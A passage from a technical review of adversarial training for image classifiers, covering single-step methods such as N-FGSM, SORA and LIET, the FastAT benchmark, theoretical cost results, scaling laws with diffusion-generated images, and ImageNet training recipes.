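*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that even before the collapse, a few FGSM examples lowered the loss instead of raising it, as happens when a step overshoots. Discouraging such examples prevented the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had lost almost all the features that several classes share. Losing them could equally be a cause or a result of the collapse.

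These explanations may describe different parts of one process. Drifting weights could make the loss more curved, and the curvature could make FGSM overshoot and leave predictable patterns in the images. Aligning gradients, penalising outlying weights and discouraging examples that lower the loss have each prevented the collapse, so the success of any one remedy is weak evidence for the explanation behind it.

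## Repaired single-step methods and their measured price, 2020 to 2026

Since 2020, researchers have published many repairs for single-step training, and the best now come close to the robust accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10. In Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark, a method called LIET reached 49.99% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, half a percentage point less than PGD training, and took 37% as long. But several repairs fail on less familiar datasets, and one that needs a few trial runs before it works can take as much compute as PGD training.

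Most repairs keep the single gradient step but change where it starts, how long it is, or how much the altered image reveals about the correct label.

### More noise and no clipping

Wong's group started FGSM at a random point within the radius and clipped the result back to the radius afterwards. In 2022 Pau de Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which doubles the range of the noise and drops the clipping, except to keep pixels between black and white. With the recommended settings, which *SORA* lists, the attack is:

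η ← a random value for each pixel, uniform between −2ε and 2ε

δ ← η + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y))

At a radius of 8/255, the noise moves a pixel by up to 16/255 in either direction, and the step then moves it by 8/255. If the gradient is positive, the pixel ends between −8/255 and +24/255 from its original value. Half of all pixels therefore end outside the radius, so the network trains on changes the attacker isn't allowed to make.

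N-FGSM's alterations typically change a pixel by 1.53ε, or about 12/255, because the noise has a mean square of 4ε²/3 and the step adds ε². Plain FGSM changes every pixel by only 8/255 and collapses, so shorter alterations cannot explain N-FGSM's stability. *SORA* attributes N-FGSM's success to variation in the length of its alterations. If the lengths vary widely, lowering the loss at only a few distances from the image does not protect a network against them.

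N-FGSM takes the same number of network passes as other single-step methods, but it lowers clean accuracy. In *SORA*'s CIFAR-10 tests on PreActResNet-18, it had 79.05% accuracy on clean images and 43.95% under AutoAttack. FGSM with Wong's random start had 82.61% and 42.48%, and PGD-10 training had 79.37% and 46.15%.

### Better starting points and hidden labels

FGSM-PGI, also from 2022, starts each attack from the alteration made to the same image in the previous epoch instead of from noise, so a single new step builds on old ones, much as in ATTA. Storing the alterations takes memory even on CIFAR-10, where Pan and Yao measured a peak of 2.5 GB, compared with 1.4 GB for N-FGSM.

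Universal perturbations avoid most of this storage. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many different images. FGSM-UAP, which Pan, Yao and a colleague published in 2024, uses such patterns as starting points and needs only 1.4 GB on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy there was 49.44%, half a percentage point below FGSM-PGI's.

LIET (2025), by Pan, Yao and two colleagues, removes label information during training because of the label leaking that Kurakin's group found in 2016. Its memory use peaked at 1.4 GB on CIFAR-10, so it evidently does not store an alteration for every training image.

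### Step sizes that follow the curvature

SORA, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adjusts the step length during training. The paper tests a collapsed CIFAR-10 network, trained with FGSM at 8/255, against FGSM steps of other lengths and compares it with a network trained using SORA.

| Length of the FGSM test step | Collapsed network | SORA network |
|---|---|---|
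| 3/255 | 38.17% | 69.41% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 63.95% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 51.78% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 40.40% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 32.92% |

The SORA network's accuracy falls steadily as the step gets longer, but the collapsed network does worse against a step of 3/255 than against one of 5/255. *SORA* calls this pattern "epsilon overfitting", meaning that the collapsed network has lowered its loss at certain distances from the image and left it high in between. Under PGD, the collapsed network scores no higher than 0.2% at any of these radii.

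A better attack would stop where the loss peaks. To estimate the peak, SORA compares the slope of the loss before and after the step. If g is the gradient at the start and g′ the gradient after a step of length α, the share of the original slope that remains is:

r = sign(g) · g′ / ‖g‖₁

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, which is the slope in the FGSM direction. If the loss along this line is a parabola, its slope changes at a constant rate and reaches zero at the peak:

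α* = α / (1 − r)

For example, if 75% of the slope remains after a step of 8/255, each further 8/255 removes another quarter of the original slope, so the peak is at 32/255. If r is −1, the loss is falling as steeply at the end of the step as it rose at the start, so the step overshot the peak, which was at 4/255. If r is 1 or more, the loss is not levelling off, and SORA takes the longest step it allows.

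The actual algorithm only approximates this formula. It averages r over recent batches, replaces α in the numerator with a constant of 0.02 (about 5/255), and caps the result at twice the radius. With these settings and a radius of 8/255, it shortens the step only when the average r drops below about 0.68. It then gives each pixel its own random step between zero and α* and, like N-FGSM, does not clip the perturbation to the radius.

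This needs no extra network passes, because the attack has already computed g, and g′ comes from continuing the weight update's backward pass to the pixels, as free training does. The estimate comes too late to use on the current batch, so SORA applies it to the next one.

The same two gradients also give a warning signal called PertAlign, the cosine of the angle between them. In one FGSM run, it began to drop around batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. Those 50 batches are about an eighth of an epoch, enough for a program to switch to a safer attack if it checks the signal at every update. In *SORA*'s own plots, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient alignment starts to drop at the same batch as PertAlign, although the paper claims that PertAlign gives an earlier warning than other measures. PertAlign's advantage is that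 it takes almost no extra computation.

On CIFAR-10 the adaptive part of SORA hardly mattered. After the first few batches the algorithm always used the longest permitted step, which made it another method with large random changes. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, 43.83%, was level with that of N-FGSM.

The adaptive part did matter on PathMNIST, a set of about 90,000 small training images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Without it, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing the random step for each pixel lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is only weak support for the idea that variety prevents the collapse, though the random start still supplied some variety.

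### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on single-step training have used different networks, schedules and tricks, which makes their results hard to compare. Pan and Yao rewrote more than twenty methods in one code base and trained them under the same conditions. They used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Each run lasted 100 epochs and used no extra data, and they trained each method with three random seeds. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack and training time for some of the methods, with standard deviations for CIFAR-10.

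| Training | CIFAR-10 | Seconds | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 19.77% | 28,573 |
| NuAT | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 10.20% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 | 19.55% | 11,200 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 | 18.74% | 10,000 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 17.87% | 35,944 |
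| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| Free | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | 13.51% | 8,293 |
| PGD, plain | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | 16.33% | 8,129 |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. FGSM-RS-CS is a variant of random-start FGSM designed to make training converge more smoothly.

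Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, LIET beats plain PGD by 5.7 points and N-FGSM beats it by 3.4, so the claim looks modest against that baseline. Weight-averaged PGD is the fairer comparison, and on CIFAR-10 it beats LIET by 0.5 points and N-FGSM by 2.7. The 0.5-point gap is small but clearly larger than the variation between runs.

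On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET and weight-averaged PGD scored about the same, but LIET took 40% of the time. On CIFAR-100, LIET scored 26.64% in 2,344 seconds, and weight-averaged PGD scored 26.90% in 7,015 seconds. The best single-step methods closely match PGD training on all three datasets and are 2.5 to 3 times as fast. N-FGSM is 3.5 to 3.6 times as fast as PGD on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but scores one to three points lower.

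GradAlign, the best-supported repair of 2020, took 20% less time than PGD on CIFAR-10 but 26% more on Tiny-ImageNet, and it was about two points less robust than PGD on both. Pass counts understate its training time. *SORA* lists GradAlign at three forward and two backward passes per update, only one more forward pass than N-FGSM, but GradAlign took 2.9 times as long as N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. The extra time goes into differentiating the gradients in its penalty.

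Pan and Yao have an interest in the outcome, because they helped devise LIET and the three methods in the benchmark that start from universal perturbations. Developers usually know how to get the best from their own methods. However, the main finding does not depend on LIET, because FGSM-PGI, which comes from a different group, is within 0.1 points of LIET on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 points on the other two datasets. The code is public, so others can check the results.

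Pan and Yao's choice of which network to test matters more. From each run they keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on images held out from training, so a run that collapses halfway is judged by a network from before the collapse. Plain FGSM scored 37.28% in the benchmark, although it ends near 0% without this selection. Its clean accuracy of 69.17% is similar to that of Wong's early-stopped network. Selecting checkpoints this way is sensible, but it makes unstable methods look safer than they would be for a developer who doesn't run multi-step tests throughout training.

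The benchmark has no standard training run, but its times allow a rough estimate of each method's total multiplier over standard training. An update with a single-step attack should take between 1.7 times (refined count) and twice (common count) as long as a standard update. Random-start FGSM took 1,902 seconds, so standard training would take roughly 950 to 1,140 seconds. That gives total multipliers of 2.3 to 2.7 for LIET, 1.7 to 2.0 for N-FGSM, and 6.2 to 7.4 for weight-averaged PGD. These figures are approximate because the times also include loading images and similar work.

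Pan and Yao don't state the radius they used. Their accuracies are typical of 8/255, and they report only one set of results per dataset, so their paper offers no evidence about larger radii.

### Larger radii and unfamiliar data

*SORA* reports CIFAR-10 results at larger radii. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under PGD-10, for networks trained at each radius.

| Training | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
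|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 79.05% / 48.73% | 69.36% / 37.54% | 61.20% / 29.23% |
| SORA | 79.90% / 48.64% | 72.18% / 37.32% | 67.66% / 27.12% |

Neither method collapsed at 16/255, where random-start FGSM ends at 0%. Another repair, MultiGrad, runs the attack from three random starts and changes only the pixels that all three runs would move in the same direction. Its score fell from 36.65% at 12/255 to 0.00% at 16/255.

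The SORA paper includes no PGD network trained at these radii. The nearest substitute is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 network at 16/255, which scored 33.24% under PGD-50. N-FGSM is four points behind that figure and was tested with a weaker attack, so the true gap is probably larger. Testing with AutoAttack, which sharply lowered GradAlign's robust accuracy at this radius, might widen it further.

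Changing the dataset caused more damage than enlarging the radius. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for the same architecture, usually trained for 30 epochs.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 42.48% | 1.03% |
| GradAlign | 42.49% | 0.77% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 1.90% |
| Free, m = 8 | 42.23% | 31.62% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 42.30% | 40.84% |
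| PGD-10 | 46.15% | 50.70% |

The seven methods are within four points of one another on CIFAR-10 but 50 points apart on PathMNIST. N-FGSM and GradAlign look reliable on the standard datasets but have almost no robustness on PathMNIST. SORA, the best single-step method in the table, is 15 points behind PGD-10.

SORA is also five points behind PGD-2, which needs three forward-backward passes per update, while SORA needs two. On an unfamiliar dataset, adding an attack step may be a better use of compute than repairing a single-step method. PGD-2 is not reliable in general, though, since some of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-2 runs apparently collapsed at 16/255.

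Single-step training nearly matched multi-step training on TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale kidney-cell images, where N-FGSM scored 48.15% at a radius of 3/255 and PGD-10 scored 48.56%. SORA scored about a point lower than N-FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet with a WideResNet, SORA scored 14.31% and N-FGSM 16.58%, which does not fit the SORA paper's claim that its method matches or beats its rivals in every setting. SORA did better on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 18.56% against 15.52%, but each figure comes from a single run.

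### Tuning and failed runs

Published training times cover one successful run with settings that were already known. The SORA paper argues that a method should not count as fast if it needs several runs to find those settings, and its experiments show how much training the search can require.

They tried seven combinations of noise range and step size for N-FGSM on PathMNIST. The recommended settings gave 18.84% accuracy under PGD-10, and the best of the seven gave 37.08%. On CIFAR-10, those best settings lowered N-FGSM's accuracy from 48.73% to 39.84%, so none of the seven worked well on both datasets. For GradAlign, they tried five penalty weights and never got above 8.65% on PathMNIST.

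Tuning can decide how NuAT compares with other single-step methods. In Pan and Yao's benchmark it had the best single-step result on CIFAR-10 but only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The SORA paper found that NuAT's usual penalty weight of 4 makes training collapse when there are many classes. With a weight of 1, NuAT reached 22.13% on CIFAR-100, the best single-step result in the paper's test on PreActResNet-18 and less than a point below PGD-10. The penalty weight may therefore explain NuAT's poor CIFAR-100 result in the benchmark. Lowering the weight was not enough on Tiny-ImageNet, where NuAT averaged 10.32% and varied widely between runs.

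Searching for good settings can quickly cancel out the time saved by single-step training. In the benchmark, a weight-averaged PGD run on CIFAR-10 takes as long as 3.6 runs of N-FGSM or 2.7 runs of LIET. Trying four settings of N-FGSM in full-length runs therefore takes longer than one PGD run, and trying seven takes nearly twice as long. PGD training has settings too, but it worked on PathMNIST with the same step size as in all the other SORA experiments. Tuning time matters less when many later runs can use the result, or when short trial runs can rule out bad settings.

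SORA claims to avoid this cost with one fixed set of settings, but those settings were chosen partly on PathMNIST, the dataset where it has its largest lead over N-FGSM. Across the 27 combinations tried there, accuracy under PGD-10 ranged from 19.90% to 46.85%, with eight combinations below 40%. On CIFAR-10, the same 27 ranged from 44.87% to 49.59%. TissueMNIST and ImageNet-100 are a fairer test of the claim because the settings were not tuned further for them, and the results there are mixed.

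Runs can also fail with good settings. In *SORA*'s CIFAR-10 tests on a ResNet-18, random-start FGSM averaged 14.15% under AutoAttack over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 20.01 points. One run at about 42.5% and two at zero would produce exactly these figures. On the closely related PreActResNet-18, all three runs succeeded. If two runs in three fail, a developer needs three on average to get one usable network. At the benchmark's speed, three runs take about 5,700 seconds, or 81% of the time of a PGD run, and the resulting network is several points less robust than a PGD-trained one.

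Early stopping would recover some robustness from the failed runs, and a signal that takes little compute to calculate, such as PertAlign, could end them sooner. PertAlign may be the most useful part of SORA, since it would work with any single-step method.

### Attacking fewer images

Some researchers have kept the multi-step attack and reduced computation in other ways. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attack only a quarter of the images in each batch, favouring those with a small margin. The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Images with small margins are close to being misclassified, so the network is more likely to learn something from attacks on them. The weight update uses the attacked quarter together with clean versions of the whole batch.

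By the usual count, PGD-10 training takes 11 forward-backward passes per image. Attacking only a quarter of the images takes an average of 2.5 passes per image and the update takes 1.25, for a total of 3.75, so training should take about 66% less time. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues measured 198.53 minutes instead of 255.62, a saving of only 22%, which they describe as nearly a factor of two. A likely reason is that GPUs work less efficiently on small batches, so attacking a quarter of the images takes more than a quarter of the time.

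The network scored 40.25% under PGD-40, compared with 38.02% for full PGD training and 30.23% when the attacked images were chosen at random. The choice of images clearly mattered, but the comparison with full PGD is doubtful. The study's standard network, trained without any attack, kept 11.55% accuracy under PGD-40, while standard networks in other studies fall to about 0% under shorter attacks at the same radius. The test was therefore probably weak, and the tables include no AutoAttack results.

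The method would also save less when combined with a single-step attack. The passes per image would fall from 2 to 1.5 by the same count, which would save at most 25% even on an ideal GPU.

### Training without input gradients

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) removes the attack altogether. The method applies to simple networks that alternate between multiplying by a weight matrix and replacing negative values with zero.

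For a given vector z, replacing the negative values with zero has the same effect as removing the part of z that points in one particular direction v:

max(0, z) = z − v(v · z)

The vector v has length 1 and is proportional to the negative part of z. For z = (3, −4), it is (0, −1), and the formula gives (3, 0). A network with L weight matrices performs this operation L − 1 times. Multiplying the operations out splits the network into a fixed linear part and a correction that responds to at most L − 1 directions in the input. The program can calculate these directions from the weights and the values of v, without computing a gradient with respect to the pixels. Training then penalises strong responses along them.

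The directions seem to matter to attacks. On MNIST, removing them from adversarial alterations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. The penalty takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, and the full method takes 8.7 times less computation than training with 40 steps.

The savings have been shown only at a very small radius. Johnson and Rim measure an alteration's Euclidean length as a percentage of the image's. Their networks match PGD-40 training up to 1.2% and PGD-3 training up to 2%, and do worse beyond those limits. The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 per pixel allows alterations about 90% as long as a typical image, because most of an MNIST image is black. The method has so far replaced the inner loop only for attacks dozens of times smaller than those in the standard test, on the easiest of the usual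 datasets.

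## More data and larger models for the most robust classifiers, 2018 to 2026

Faster attacks reduce only one of the three factors that determine how much compute a training run takes. The other two, the number of updates and the size of the model, grew enormously over the same years. One of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, from 2024, scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, more than 23 points above the best single-step methods. Its developers still used a ten-step attack and got most of their gain from more images and a larger network.

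### What theory says about the cost

Some theoretical results suggest that part of this growth is unavoidable. They concern different parts of the training cost, and real image classifiers only loosely meet their assumptions.

The best-known result comes from *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which uses a simple model in which an image is a list of d numbers. The average image is θ for one class and −θ for the other. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and every image is its class average plus Gaussian noise. If the noise per entry grows no faster than d^(1/4), a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. Keeping that accuracy when an attacker may change each entry by up to ε takes a number of examples that grows as ε²√d, unless ε is very small. No learning method can reduce that number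 by more than a logarithmic factor, however much computation it uses.

A case with d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, shows why. The noise has a standard deviation of 4, and the classifier's weights are the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). With one example, the weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 3.3. This noise nearly cancels out on an ordinary image, so the classifier gets fewer than one in a thousand wrong. But an attacker can exploit every noisy weight. With ε = 0.5, they can lower the score by 0.5 × 3.3 × 3,072 ≈ 5,050. The average score is 3,072, so the attack succeeds on about 98% of images. Averaging ten examples shrinks the weights to an average size of 1.3. The attacker can then lower the score by about 2,000, and fewer than 1% of attacks succeed.

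A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so by the √d rule a classifier for such photographs would need seven times as many training examples. But the rule depends on the noise being Gaussian. In a second model, where every entry is +1 or −1, Schmidt's group found that one example is again enough if the classifier first rounds each entry to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer.

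*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a lower bound on the number of parameters a network needs to fit its training data smoothly. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples of dimension d more closely than the noise should allow, its output must change with a slope of at least about √(nd/p) somewhere. A smooth fit therefore needs roughly n × d parameters. For CIFAR-10 that is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million, while about 50,000 would be enough to fit the labels without smoothness. The proof assumes that the data spread out in all d dimensions, but real images vary in far fewer directions, which should lower the requirement. The law also covers only networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, and a network that sees each of several hundred million images once or twice is unlikely to do so.

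*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task for which good weights for a robust classifier are hard to find, even though such a classifier exists and a modest number of examples contains enough information to find it. An ordinary classifier is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes an exponential number of steps for any algorithm that learns only from approximate averages over the data, as gradient descent broadly does. A faster attack or a larger network would not remove this barrier. However, the task is artificial, and nobody has shown that classifying photographs resembles it.

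*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that, for networks that replace negative values with zero, checking whether any input in a given region can produce a given output is NP-complete. Solving the inner loop exactly, by finding the worst permitted alteration, is at least as hard, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. This applies to exact answers on the hardest networks. Training only needs alterations good enough to learn from, and single-step methods often find those with one gradient. None of the four results implies that training must use a multi-step attack.

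### How much robustness extra compute buys

The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% for Mądry's network to 71% in 2023. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues observed that many of the best models were very large networks from industrial labs, and asked how much longer spending could raise the record.

They trained 320 WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The runs used between one and ten attack steps, 100 or 400 epochs, two different losses, and either no generated images or a million of them. The group divided the runs into 19 bands by the number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOPs), took the best AutoAttack score in each band and fitted a power law:

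accuracy = C × (FLOPs)^α

The best fit had an exponent of α = 0.01. At that rate, 100 times as much compute multiplies accuracy by 100^0.01, or about 1.05, which would raise a score of 57% to 60%. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to compute, with an exponent of 0.95. Debenedetti and colleagues write that standard training gains much more from additional compute.

The fit is unreliable outside the range of these runs. Going from 60% to 70% would take about 5 million times the compute if α is exactly 0.01, but only about 30,000 times if it is 0.0149, which rounds to the same value. The group's best network also scored 60.14%, when the record was already 71%. The group had tried to reproduce a 2021 recipe by Sven Gowal and colleagues but got 59.92% instead of the published 63.58%. It took this as a sign that the leading recipes are sensitive to small details, so scores can differ by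 several points for reasons unrelated to compute.

The group trained a separate model to predict a training run's robust accuracy from its settings. The three most useful settings were whether the run used generated images, which loss it used and how many parameters the network had. The number of attack steps, which accounts for most of the computation in an update, was not among them. In runs that used generated images, the choice of loss mattered less and the size of the network mattered more.

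### Training on generated images

Researchers first got more data by adding photographs. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues showed that additional unlabelled images substantially improved robustness. In 2021 several groups used images from generative models instead, so they could enlarge the training set without collecting more photographs. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues trained a network with 50 million images generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. The network reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

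*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) collects results that show how much generated images help. A WideResNet-34-10 trained without them scored 55.27% under AutoAttack. The slightly smaller WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.35% with a million generated images and 67.31% with 20 million. Training also became longer, from 200 epochs to 400 and then 2,400, but length alone explains little of the second gain, because doubling the epochs from 400 to 800 with the same million images added only 0.6 points.

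These generators learn from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so they add variety but no new real images. The variety probably helps mainly by preventing robust overfitting, because the network no longer sees the same images hundreds of times. Researchers have usually attributed the success of diffusion models to better image quality, but Huang and colleagues question this. They point to evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, which may make them useful for training in a way that quality scores do not measure.

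Debenedetti's group left image generation out of its compute totals, calling it negligible and noting that many training runs can share the same images. That is reasonable for a million images that a network sees many times, but less clearly so for the largest run by Bartoldson and colleagues, which used 300 million different images, most of them once or twice. Their best generators took about 20 denoising steps per image, with one or two passes through the generator per step. An adversarial update takes as much compute as 27 forward passes through the classifier. If a pass through either network took the same compute, generating the images would add roughly 45–90% to the run's compute. With a generator that needs a fifth as much compute per pass, it would add 9–18%. If other runs reused the images, this extra compute would be spread across them.

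### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson's group studied how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger network and more images. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, and rarely showed a network the same image twice. The images came from seven generators of varying quality, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero when the two match.

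Their main formula predicts a network's loss on attacked test images from its number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second shrinks as the data grow. E is the loss that remains with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Image quality affects both of the other constants:

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

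B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

Poor images therefore raise the floor and reduce how much additional data can help. The group fitted the main constants to 40 runs with the best generator, then fitted the two quality exponents to runs with three other generators. The formula also predicted the results for two generators left out of the fit.

The record run trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million images, and the best generator's FID was 1.65. For this run, the formula gives a loss of about 0.70, made up of 0.06 for the network's limited size, 0.08 for limited data and 0.56 for the floor. The group's conversion from loss to accuracy (1.2575 − 0.7496 × L) then gives about 74%, close to the measured 73.71%. The conversion predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

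According to the formula, doubling both that network's size and its data would take four times the compute and raise accuracy by about 1.5 points. With images of this quality, even unlimited compute would leave four-fifths of the network's current loss and raise accuracy only to about 84%.

Adversarially training a network with N parameters on D images takes roughly 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with 6 × N × D for ordinary training of a language model with N parameters on D tokens. The constant is much larger for images mainly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, and partly because of the ten-step attack. With good images, the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute comes from increasing N and D at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a network about 3 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. With images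 from the worst generator, the best split of the same increase was a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images.

By this standard the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters and about 100 million training images, was too large for its data. Bartoldson's group used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on about 340 million images. The smaller network scored 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher, and takes less than a third of the compute to run after training. A developer who wants an even smaller model can halve the optimal size by using about 10% more training compute. Robustness therefore depends less on model size than the earlier records suggested, although the optimal size still grows with the compute budget.

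The record run's total multiplier is still very large. As a baseline, take a WideResNet-28-10, which has 36 million parameters, trained in the ordinary way for 200 epochs of CIFAR-10:

- The attack and the TRADES loss make each update 9 times as expensive.
- The network sees 500 million images instead of 10 million, a factor of 50.
- The network is about 10 times as large.

Together these factors give a multiplier of about 4,600. If the developer could replace the ten-step attack with a single step with no loss, the first factor would fall from 9 to 3 and the multiplier to about 1,500. The ordinary network would also be more accurate on clean images. Mądry's standard network scored 95.2%, compared with 93.68% for the record holder.

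The result also shows that a simple power law can be far off. The record run used roughly 34 times the compute of the largest runs by Debenedetti's group. The power law they fitted would predict a rise from 60% to about 62%, but the network scored nearly 74%. Most of the underestimate probably came from limiting every run to a million generated images.

### A ceiling near 90%

If the generated images were perfect, with an FID of zero, the floor would drop to 0.48 and the ceiling would rise to about 90%. Bartoldson's group estimates that reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 graphics cards. That is roughly 700 million times the compute of the record run, too large an extrapolation to check by experiment. A better architecture or training method could also change the constants.

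To find out why the ceiling is below 100%, the group looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that the record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people classified the attacked images and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions. If people would classify all the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

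Some attacks had changed what the picture showed. The group judged 727 of the images invalid because too few participants, counting an AI model used as a fourth participant alongside the humans, could recognise the labelled class. In 39% of these, the network and most people gave the same wrong answer, such as "dog" for an altered picture of a horse. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

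This is good evidence that a radius of 8/255 sometimes lets the attacker change the correct answer on such small pictures, which no amount of training should overcome. The exact human figure is much less certain, because all three participants belonged to the research team and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people. Attacks on another network would produce different images and perhaps a different human score. The match between the human average and the scaling law's ceiling may therefore be partly a coincidence.

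### Diffusion models as teachers

Diffusion models can also help train classifiers without generating images. To remove noise from a picture, a diffusion model has to represent what the picture shows, and in 2026 Huang's group used these internal representations to guide the classifier. Their method passes a slightly noisy version of each training image through a frozen diffusion model. It also adds a term to the classifier's loss that encourages the classifier's representation of the attacked image to be similar to the diffusion model's representation. A small extra network translates between the two representations during training.

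The extra term, which uses a diffusion model, adds only about 4% to training time on CIFAR-10, because the diffusion model runs once per image while the attack needs many passes through the classifier. With a million generated images, a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the term reached 64.09% robust accuracy in 400 epochs. The same network reached 63.96% in 800 epochs without it, so the method roughly halved the compute for that level of robustness. The advantage was smaller with 20 million images, where the method raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86%.

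Huang's group also tried replacing the diffusion model's representations with those of an ordinary classifier, which had the same architecture as the diffusion model's encoder and was trained on noisy images. Robust accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% reached without a teacher. The diffusion model's benefit therefore seems to depend on learning to generate images, and cannot come from exposure to noise alone.

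The table tracks the best CIFAR-10 results. Image counts are calculated from epochs where necessary, and operation counts from model size, image count and attack steps.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Images seen | Attack steps | Training operations | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's WideResNet | 2017 | 46 million | 10 million | 7 | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 267 million | 100 million | 10 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 70.69% |
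| WideResNet-82-8 | 2024 | 79 million | about 340 million | 10 | 2 × 10²⁰ | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 366 million | 500 million | 10 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 73.71% |
| ViT-B/2 with diffusion teacher | 2026 | about 85 million | 100 million | 10 | – | 72.03% |

The 2026 network in the last row is a vision transformer, which splits an image into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. It scored lower than the 2024 record holder but trained on a fifth as many images. Without the diffusion teacher, the same kind of network had reached 71.31%.

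*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the 73.71% network's score to 75.28% without further adversarial training, by adding operations that suppress small variations in the network's internal features.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their AutoAttack scores, excludes defences that rely on randomness or an optimisation loop at test time, so its competitive entries rely on adversarial training. Single-step methods have made this training affordable for groups with small budgets, but all four record networks since 2023 in the table were trained against a stronger, ten-step attack.

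### ImageNet: a better start and fewer attack steps

On ImageNet, by contrast, most of the leading models at the usual radius of 4/255 were trained with only one to three attack steps. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that the initial weights and the training recipe mattered far more than adding another attack step.

They started adversarial training from a network already trained to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures. This also let them use heavy data augmentation, which mixes and distorts the training images and had caused adversarial training from random weights to fail. The table shows the effect on a ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters, after they replaced its first layer with a short series of convolutions. The number of passes follows the common count and excludes the ordinary pretraining.

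| Adversarial training | Attack steps | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, 50 epochs | 2 | 150 | 64.2% | 37.6% |
| Pretrained start, 50 epochs | 2 | 150 | 69.1% | 42.2% |
| With heavy augmentation, 50 epochs | 2 | 150 | 69.1% | 47.5% |
| The same, 300 epochs | 2 | 900 | 72.7% | 49.5% |
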